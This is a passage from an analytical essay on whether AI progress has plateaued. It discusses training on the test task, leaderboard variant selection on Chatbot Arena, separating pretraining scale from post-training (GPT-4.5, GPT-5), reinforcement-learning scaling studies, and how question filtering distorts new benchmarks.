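This comparison is useful because it requires no extra training. Evaluators often can't get the probabilities from closed models, but they could remove the answer options, ask for a written answer, and check whether a newer model keeps its lead.

On a chart of the best accuracy at each level of training compute, newer models added less than a fifth as much area once older and newer models had equal practice. This is strong evidence that most of the apparent efficiency gains on these two tests came from practice. The comparison holds compute fixed, so it isn't evidence against the gains from using more compute. It also leaves out savings in running costs. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but is much more expensive to run.

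The study includes no reasoning models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar effects on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA, and in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. But it is unknown how much of today's frontier progress would remain if every model received the same training for the benchmark.

### Rankings after equal preparation

If models differ in how well their developers prepared them for each test, different benchmarks will rank them differently. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same preparation for each of 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's own training questions, making 1,464 copies in total.

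They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Without ties, two benchmarks agreed on average on 76% of model pairs before preparation and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

Fine-tuning might have made the models artificially alike, so the team also ranked the base models, before fine-tuning, by how well they predicted text published in 2025, which none of them could have seen in training. This ranking had an average τ of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after preparation. Equal preparation therefore seems to reveal differences that already existed.

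The results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and almost any fair test will rank a 14-billion-parameter model above a tiny one. The team also left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning went wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models did not improve. Those benchmarks might have shown less agreement.

The method can be adapted to show whether progress has slowed, which a ranking can't do. An evaluator could fine-tune last year's best model and this year's on the same practice questions, then compare the newer model's lead before and after. If a ten-point lead shrinks to one point, most of the apparent progress came from preparation for the benchmark. If the models were tied and the newer one now leads by five points, the older model had been better prepared, and the plateau was an artifact. This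 comparison can be difficult to run because many benchmarks have no training questions and some companies don't let outsiders easily fine-tune their models.

### Choosing among private variants

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorise. Its score comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πᵢ and beats model j with probability

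P = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the leaderboard's scale, a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies privately tested many unreleased variants and could then publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate vision leaderboard.

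The version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked near the top was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and people could not download it. A progress chart that included its score would overstate how capable Meta's released model was. The next model might then look like no progress, even if it was much better than the released one.

Picking the best of several scores is misleading even when all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

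LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, points out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference is ordinary noise. It also rejects the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which put the gain from picking the best variant at about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. The simulated gain depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ. LMArena calculates that picking the best of 50 tests with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

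That figure is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 0.9 percentage points, or about 6 points on the Arena scale. The best of 50 identical models would score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, which is 14 points.

But variants usually differ in how much voters like them, and fresh votes don't remove that part of the gain. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The best private result would then be about 42 points above the average, and about 38 of those points would remain after any number of new votes. LMArena counts such a gain as a real improvement. The chosen variant is better at winning votes, but finding out whether it is better at anything else requires another test.

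Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Arena data in fine-tuning | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
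| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a static test without human votes, so the result doesn't show how much the same data would raise an Arena score. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that training can greatly improve one score without improving another. MMLU is a weak comparison, though, because it mainly tests knowledge, and practice at conversation would add little knowledge. A different test of conversation or writing would have better shown how narrow the gain was.

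Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The dispute led to LMArena's September 2025 policy, which lets all providers test several unreleased variants and marks a model's score as preliminary until it has enough votes cast after its release. This deals with lucky scores, but LMArena still gives companies conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models, so they can continue to train for what Arena users ask.

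### Checking whether gains lie on the common factor

Evaluators who can neither inspect nor retrain a model can still compare its gains across many benchmarks. The ECI's equation works for this if we write it in log-odds and add a remainder u:

z = α(C − D) + u

Here z is the model's score in log-odds, and α and D are again the benchmark's slope and difficulty. The capability C is the common factor because it affects the score on every benchmark, while u is specific to one model and one benchmark.

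Suppose that last year's model scored 50% on a coding test, exactly as its capability predicted. The new model's C, estimated from all the other benchmarks, is 0.5 higher, and the coding test's slope is 2. The expected gain is 1 unit of log-odds, which would bring the score to 73%. If the model scores 88%, it has gained 2 units, and the rise in C explains only half of that gain. The estimate of C has to leave out the coding test, because otherwise the test's own high score would raise the prediction.

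A large u could come from practising the format or from a real but specialised skill, so it doesn't prove that the gain is false. New coding tasks in a different format can help to separate the two explanations. Scores on other subjects can't, because they should stay the same under either explanation.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. The largest component captured about half the variation in the data behind the ECI. All its weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

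The next component was barely larger than random data would produce. It was high for models that did well on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 had the lowest. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents and suggests that a company can move its models at least a little in a direction it chooses.

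The size of the common factor is uncertain because many models lack scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which may make the scores look more alike than they are. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. But it cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. Someone investigating a recent plateau should therefore look at the gains between recent models rather than correlations over the whole period.

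The check fails if developers train for nearly all the benchmarks at once, because then the common factor itself rises. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for such a rise, and benchmark scores look much the same under either. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability improves performance on everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each because customers want them all.

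The results for equally prepared models don't settle whether the scores reflect a single ability or separate skills. After preparation, the largest component explained 86% of the variation, up from 70%, which seems to favour a single ability. But Zhang and colleagues had to prepare each model separately for every benchmark, as one would also expect if each skill needed its own practice.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and seeing whether the scores follow the common factor. But outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data. People also tend to notice new tests on which the best models do badly, so the tests that become well known may make the common factor look weaker than it is.

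### Gains outside mathematics and programming

The acceleration that came with reasoning models is clearest in the areas where targeted training is easiest. Epoch AI found it in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. Its April 2026 report warned that all three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, which companies have deliberately worked on. Progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. An index based on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and METR's study of rejected patches suggests that even in programming, passing the tests overstates how useful the code is.

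Few benchmarks outside mathematics and programming can compare models over several years, so it is equally hard to show that progress has stalled in all other fields and that it has accelerated in every field. Chatbot Arena covers a wide range of everyday requests, but private selection and training on its users' prompts affect its scores too.

A useful test would be to have professionals grade old and new models' work on a task such as drafting contracts. The graders wouldn't know which model wrote each draft, and the drafts would be mixed together so that any change in the graders' standards affected them all equally. If the gains are as large as the ECI predicts, the improvement extends beyond mathematics and programming. If they are much smaller, the index has been overstating progress for people who do that kind of work.

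### When training for the task is real progress

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. If a task is useful, a model that has learned to do it is better, however it learned. They compare it to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which lies at 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers let everyone do so rather than ban it.

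This argument is a good answer to claims about a particular task. If models repair more unfamiliar bugs than last year's did, progress in software repair hasn't stopped, even if the improvement came entirely from training on similar bugs. The newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K also reflected real skill at school mathematics, as long as it held up on new problems. The argument is much weaker for the 7-point lead on MMLU, because hardly anyone needs a model that is good at choosing between lettered options.

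Rising scores in mathematics and programming don't refute the claim that general ability has stalled, because models could improve in those areas without improving in, say, legal reasoning or planning a building project. Refuting it would require gains on tasks that developers haven't trained for, or on so many different tasks that training for each one is an unlikely explanation.

If developers stop training for a task and other abilities don't transfer well to it, scores may level off even though models could easily improve. Epoch AI notes, for example, that Claude models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics while Anthropic concentrated on coding agents. When a model's weights are available, researchers can test for this by fine-tuning it on a modest number of similar tasks. If its score on new tasks then jumps, the plateau came from a lack of practice rather than a limit on what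 the model could learn.

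## Separating pretraining scale from post-training quality

Many plateau claims are only about pretraining, and say that using larger base models or more training data no longer improves results much. Testing such a claim requires models that differ only in pretraining, and companies rarely release them. A new model usually has both a new base and new post-training, so its score reflects both.

The scores in this table are invented.

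| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 50 | 70 |
| Large base model | 58 | 80 |

Suppose a small model scores 50 with old post-training and 70 with new, while a large model scores 58 and 80. The larger base adds 8 points under the old post-training and 10 under the new. If the company releases only the large model with old post-training and the small one with new, the extra pretraining will look useless or even harmful. Comparing the large model with new post-training to the small one with old can lead to the opposite mistake of crediting scale with all 30 points, when new post-training accounts for at least 20 of them.

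The large base also gains slightly more from the new post-training than the small base does, 22 points compared with 20. If real models behave like this, testing a large base with old post-training understates the benefit of the extra scale.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) calls it the company's largest chat model yet and a step forward in scaling both pretraining and post-training. According to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), post-training combined new supervision techniques with traditional methods like those used for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model, so it roughly corresponds to the 58 in the table.

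GPT-4.5's exact size is unknown. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI did not disclose the model's parameter count, architecture, training data or training methods. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* cites estimates of about ten times GPT-4's training compute, which could come from five times the parameters and twice the data, but notes that no released numbers support them. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists prices 15 times GPT-4o's for input and ten times for output, which probably reflect the model's size.

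OpenAI published these scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini at its high setting:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
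| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 69.1% | 74.4% | – |

The last column explains much of the disappointment, since OpenAI's largest model trailed a "mini" model by 50 points in mathematics and 23 in software repair. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) said that pretraining had begun to offer diminishing returns. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Its Largest AI Model Yet in Research Preview* (2025) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model. The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"* noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it described as significantly smaller, did better in many areas.

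None of these comparisons isolates the effect of pretraining scale. o3-mini had reasoning training that GPT-4.5 lacked, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from another company with its own data and methods. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4.5 was also at a disadvantage because its training data ended in October 2023 and synthetic data had improved since then. The comparison with o3-mini also depends on the benchmark, since GPT-4.5 scored three times as high as o3-mini on SWE-Lancer.

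GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it isn't a reasoning model either and had similar post-training. GPT-4.5 beat it on all six benchmarks, by 18 points on GPQA and 27 on AIME 2024. GPT-4.5 probably didn't see the AIME 2024 problems in pretraining, because the competition took place after its October 2023 data cutoff. But scale may not explain the whole lead. OpenAI had developed new ways to train GPT-4.5 on data from smaller models, and it ran the tests itself.

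The size of the lead can't be converted into a gain per unit of compute because OpenAI's table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, while the estimate of ten times the compute is relative to GPT-4.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tried to get around this with Meta's Llama 3 models. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so their methods were probably similar. tmychow used them to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, then projected from GPT-4 to a model with ten times as much. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the projection.

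This is good evidence that GPT-4.5 was better than GPT-4 by a worthwhile amount, but weaker evidence that returns to scale hadn't fallen. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4. If better methods had doubled the value of each unit of compute in that time, ten times the compute should have had the effect of 20 times as much, and a model that only matched the projection for ten times would have fallen short.

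Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, made a narrower claim. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) quotes him as saying that o1's lead on most problems showed pretraining wasn't the best place to spend compute in 2025, but that pretraining "isn't dead". These statements are consistent, as the invented table shows. New post-training adds 20 points to the small model and a larger base adds only 8, so a company might sensibly pay for the post-training first even though scale still helps.

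### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship, was an even worse test of scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run very likely took less compute than GPT-4.5's, whereas earlier generations had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. A model with less pretraining can't show what more pretraining would have achieved, although Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how the drop in compute seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead.

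Epoch AI's explanation is that additional compute had come to improve performance much more in post-training than in pretraining. Until recently, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning techniques then made it possible to cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

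Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new post-training techniques to GPT-4.5 because doing so would have taken too many experiments and too much time, since larger models are slower to run during post-training and competitors were gaining ground. OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to serve, though it could have got one by training a small model to imitate a large one.

All of this is inference from outside OpenAI. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. Its account is plausible, but OpenAI's choice could also mean that the company had privately found weak returns to pretraining.

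Epoch AI expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require much more total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but checking the prediction requires a reliable figure for the model's training compute.

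According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. At the fivefold annual growth rate of the largest training runs, compute would have increased about 56-fold over the same time. Frontier scores from those years therefore provide little evidence of what a large increase in pretraining would have done.

### Better comparisons and their weaknesses

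Evaluators can remove post-training from the comparison by testing the base models. They can measure how well each model predicts unseen text, or give it few-shot prompts, which contain several solved examples before the real question. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, used eight examples per prompt because their base models couldn't reliably follow instructions.

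Few-shot scores can still understate what a base model knows. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to finish with an answer in the required format, and that reinforcement learning corrected this. Scores tended to improve more on problems where the model had failed this way more often, though the correlation was only 0.26. Some of the apparent gain in mathematical ability therefore came from finishing with an answer in the required format.

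Prediction loss avoids the format problem, but it doesn't fully measure what post-training can bring out. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes research on coverage, the probability that a base model assigns to good answers. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts will usually fail on the first try, but it has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make those successes more frequent. Two base models with the same loss may differ in how often they produce these rare successes.

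Another approach is to give every base model the same post-training. This isolates the base model's contribution, but only under that recipe. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that using higher numerical precision in a model's last layer raised the estimated performance ceiling of an 8-billion-parameter model from 52% to 61%. After they improved the rest of the recipe, the same change made little difference to that model but still helped a larger one. Leaving it out of the final recipe would therefore have held back only the larger model, even though both received the same post-training.

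A post-training recipe can also work better for one model family than another. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment with the number game Countdown in which Qwen-2.5-3B improved substantially while Llama-3.2-3B soon plateaued under identical training. The two models are the same size, so the difference must come from something else about the base models.

The stage at which evaluators compare models also matters. Developers usually fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that more passes through the same solutions could raise the score after fine-tuning but lower the final score after reinforcement learning. With Qwen3 models, more fine-tuning examples greatly improved the score after fine-tuning but left the final score unchanged. Evaluators should therefore compare finished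 models, ideally after trying several post-training recipes on each base model.

Comparing models at equal inference budgets is more practical because it measures how well each performs for the same money. At GPT-4.5's launch price, one answer cost as much as ten answers of the same length from GPT-4o. A cheap model that solves a task on 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. It could beat a larger model that succeeds half the time if a test or a person can pick out the correct answer. Prices include profit margins and change over time, so a result at equal cost may not hold at equal compute.

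Evaluators can estimate what post-training adds by comparing several post-trained versions of the same base model. If a model with newer post-training matches one with older post-training and ten times as much pretraining compute, the newer post-training is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI has made this kind of estimate for reasoning techniques. The factor can vary with the size of the base model, so an estimate from small models may be wrong for large ones.

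### Whether larger bases gain more from reinforcement learning

Studies with open models can fill in all four cells of the table. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and tested on 500 others. Their results fit the equation

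log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), with k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where L is the share of problems the model fails, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and N is the number of parameters. E sets the starting level, and k is how fast failures fall as compute grows. If k is 0.1, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the failures.

Larger models had a higher k, the speed of learning, but the advantage levelled off beyond 32 billion parameters. As model size increases, k approaches a limit, K, and it reaches half that limit at size N₀. If N₀ were 10 billion, for example, k would be 41% of its limit at 7 billion parameters, 88% at 72 billion and 99% at 720 billion. A levelling off in the speed of learning doesn't mean that a larger base model stops being better.

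Khatri and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout, which has 16 expert sub-networks and uses about 17 billion parameters at a time. Scout beat the smaller model's result with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, and its estimated ceiling was much higher. The two models also differ in architecture, so size may not explain the whole advantage.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern with agents of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Under all four reward schemes, the larger models learned faster and performed better at the end, and the gaps widened during training.

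Bansal and colleagues got a different result when they trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on the same 50 billion tokens (pieces of text). The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after reinforcement learning, but gained no more from it than the smaller model did. When they instead added 10 billion tokens, mostly mathematics and reasoning, to the smaller model's pretraining, it gained substantially more from reinforcement learning.

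The disagreement may come partly from how much data the larger model had. Fifty billion tokens was about 2.5 times the amount usually considered optimal for the small model, but only about 60% of the optimal amount for the large one. The measure of improvement matters too. If one model goes from 50% to 70% and another from 58% to 78%, both gain 20 points. But the first cuts its failures by 40% and the second by 48%, so the second would count as the faster learner under Tan's equation.

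Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied model size and data separately by using chess. They pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted

R = f(loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

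Here R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C₀ is a fixed reference amount of reinforcement-learning compute. The function f gives R at C₀, and g gives the gain in R from each tenfold increase in C.

Models with lower prediction loss almost always scored higher after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 depending on C₀. Models pretrained on more data also tended to improve faster (correlation 0.84), while model size had a smaller effect. This fits Bansal's finding that extra data helped more than extra parameters. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens.

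The chess study also produced a false plateau. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already close to the maximum score, so they seemed to gain little from reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues therefore fitted their equation to harder puzzles, where the models still had room to improve.

*EvoLM* (2025) reports diminishing returns from excessive pretraining and post-training in more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters. This is a reason to expect smaller gains when a company keeps training a model of fixed size, but not necessarily when it increases model size and data together.

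In all the direct comparisons of model sizes, the larger base model scored higher after the same reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether it also improved more. If a small model with better post-training beats a large one, that isn't evidence that scale has stopped helping. These experiments covered only mathematics, chess and a few other tasks, and most used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the pattern could be different for frontier models.

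### When post-training hides a slowdown

Good post-training can also keep scores rising after pretraining has stalled. In this hypothetical series, an evaluator applies the same old post-training method to each year's new base model, while the company releases that model with its newest method.

| Year | Base with old post-training | Added by newer post-training | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
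| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 2 | 60 |
| 3 | 59 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 | 80 |

Published scores rise by ten points every year, although the base models have barely improved since year 2. If post-training adds nothing further in year 5, the published score will flatten, and observers may date the stall in pretraining two years too late. The published scores show that the company's models didn't stop improving in year 3, but not whether its pretraining stalled then.

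Companies say that their pretraining is still improving. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called GPT-4.5 proof that the company could continue the scaling paradigm, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has also reported a fall in log-perplexity since GPT-4, which suggests the same. Both claims come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in them. Even if the perplexity figures are accurate, judging the returns to scale requires knowing how much more compute each improvement took. A fall of 0.1 from ten times the compute would be a much better return than the same fall from 1,000 times the compute.

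While companies keep their base models and compute figures private, outsiders can't tell how much of a new closed model's gain came from a larger base, better data or better post-training. A disappointing large model could have a weak base or unsuitable post-training. Epoch AI notes, for instance, that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best competing models.

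A company could largely separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving last year's base model this year's post-training and publishing its score next to the new model's. Outsiders can run this experiment on open-weight base models, and *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a test that needs no post-training. The test measures how well a base model distinguishes answers that meet detailed criteria from answers that don't. Across models from different organisations, this measure correlated at 0.91 with the finished models' scores on one instruction-following benchmark. If new base models stopped improving on such a test while the finished models' scores kept rising, post-training might be hiding a slowdown in the gains from pretraining.

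## Adding tests for abilities the older ones do not cover

Developers increasingly use post-training to teach models to work through long tasks and to use tools, and many older benchmarks involve neither. New questions in the same format don't fix this, because they don't test those abilities either.

### What one short answer leaves out

On MMLU, a model reads a question and picks one of four answers. The test doesn't involve managing files or running programs, so a model can get much better at both without scoring higher.

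OpenAI describes an improvement in GPT-6 Astra that older tests don't measure. In a long coding session, the text eventually fills the context window, which is the amount a model can handle at once. Earlier models then relied on compaction, which replaces older text with a summary that might leave out why an attempted repair had failed. Astra can keep notes and search the older text. MMLU's multiple-choice questions are too short to fill the context window, so this ability can't raise a model's score on them.

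Reliability can also improve without changing the score from a single run. Suppose one model always solves the same 80% of questions, and another has an 80% chance of solving any question on each attempt. Both score about 80% in a single run. If a user needs five correct results in a row on the same kind of question, the first model succeeds on 80% of the questions and the second on about 33% (0.8⁵).

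Self-correction raises a score only if the mistake would have changed the answer. This happens often in competition mathematics, where a single number may depend on dozens of steps, but rarely when a model just has to recall a fact.

### MMLU's flat stretch

Lee reports that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that o3 scored 93%, a gain of less than 7 points in 25 months. Scores rose much faster over parts of the same period on other kinds of test, including GDPval, which measures how often professionals judge a model's work to be at least as good as an expert's.

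| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | GPT-4, March 2023: 86.4% | o3, April 2025: 93% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | GPT-4 Turbo, late 2023: 2.8% | GPT-5, August 2025: 65% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPT-4o, May 2024: 9.3% | o3-mini (high), January 2025: 87.3% |
| GDPval (professional work) | GPT-4o, May 2024: 13.7% | GPT-5, August 2025: 38.8% |

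The software figures come from Obsolete and the mathematics figures from OpenAI's results for GPT-4.5. The GDPval figures come from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* and CoinGeek. MMLU was also flat during the ECI's acceleration in April 2024 and during a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024.

MMLU scores were also near their ceiling, so their flatness alone doesn't prove that the test missed new abilities. MMMLU, a multilingual version, is better evidence. GPT-4o scored 81.5% on it and o3-mini 81.1%, more than ten points below MMLU's noise ceiling. Yet o3-mini led by 78 points on AIME 2024 and by 30 on SWE-bench Verified, progress that MMMLU did not show. o3-mini is probably the smaller model, so better reasoning may have made up for knowing less on MMMLU.

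### Tests built from people's work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a slide deck or a spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For a public set of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same field compared models' work with an expert's without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The scores of OpenAI's successive models had risen roughly linearly.

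This kind of grading is noisy. Two experts agreed on only 71% of comparisons, and they could sometimes recognise a model by its style or, occasionally with Grok, because it mentioned its own name. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work more thoroughly raised its win rate by 5 points, so a change of prompt could hide several months of progress or be mistaken for it. OpenAI also built the test and sells some of the models being tested.

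Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which models get web access and a command line and are rated through blind comparisons. On its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 1,890 points and GPT-5.5 ranked second. These ratings can't extend the series that ended at 47.6%, because they don't give a win rate against human experts.

By late 2026, the best scores on several of the harder question-and-answer tests were also at or near the maximum. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 22% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, where the best score is now 100%, and at 10% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best is now 96%. Interactive tests leave more room for improvement. Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also claims that the model leads in browsing and in computer use, where a model operates ordinary programs through the screen.

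There can still be progress in cost when models tie on such tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its index of coding agents, at about 60% of the cost per task.

Work-based tests also leave out parts of real work. GDPval describes each task in full and allows no questions, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they got less context. Witkin points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents and take place in settings that hardly change, and that a single mistake rarely matters much. In METR's original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Lee adds that in a real workplace, goals change along the way and people may disagree about whether the result is good. Rising scores on GDPval are therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at projects that last for months.

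### Why new benchmarks start low and climb steeply

New benchmarks can also exaggerate progress, because their builders often keep only the tasks that current models fail. Suppose a team writes 1,000 tasks, and the best models of three successive years solve 600, 700 and 800 of them. The team keeps the 400 that the first model failed. The second model solves 130 of these, and the third solves 210.

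| Model | Score on all 1,000 tasks | Score on the 400 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60% | 0% |
| Year 2 | 70% | 32.5% |
| Year 3 | 80% | 52.5% |

On the full set, each model gains ten points. On the filtered set, the first gain is 32.5 points, mostly because the total is divided by 400 tasks instead of 1,000. The rest comes from 30 tasks that the first model solved and the second failed, all of which the filter had removed. The next gain is only 20 points, so the filtered test first exaggerates progress and then shows a slowdown that didn't happen.

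For Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues screened text-and-image questions against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions against those four plus two more OpenAI models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review, although some attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

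At launch, the four main screening models scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, low scores that Phan and colleagues call "partially by design". The scores were above zero because a model's answers vary from run to run, and Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Grok 2 was not used in the screening but scored only 3.0%, so the filter seems to have also removed many of the questions that other models of that time could answer.

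o3-mini, which wasn't among the screening models either, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%, from Gemini 3.1. Since neither model helped to select the questions, most of that 31-point rise can't come from screening one of the two models and not the other. The starting point was still artificially low, and wrong answer keys that survived the screening distort the scores further.

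Screening can affect some developers' models more than others'. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, screened four older language tests with 18 models. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models had scored 80% to 90%. After screening with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Models built on the same base as the screening model lost the most, and the ranking depended on which model did the screening. If a company's next model shares a base with the one that screened the questions, the company's progress could look slower than its rivals' for this reason alone.

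*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested how filtering questions against one model affects its gap to a stronger one. The study used 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and showed models only the answer options. Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed 38% correctly, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Ovcharov then removed the questions Haiku had guessed correctly in at least five of eight tries. On the remaining 8,128 questions, Haiku scored 20% and GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 52%.

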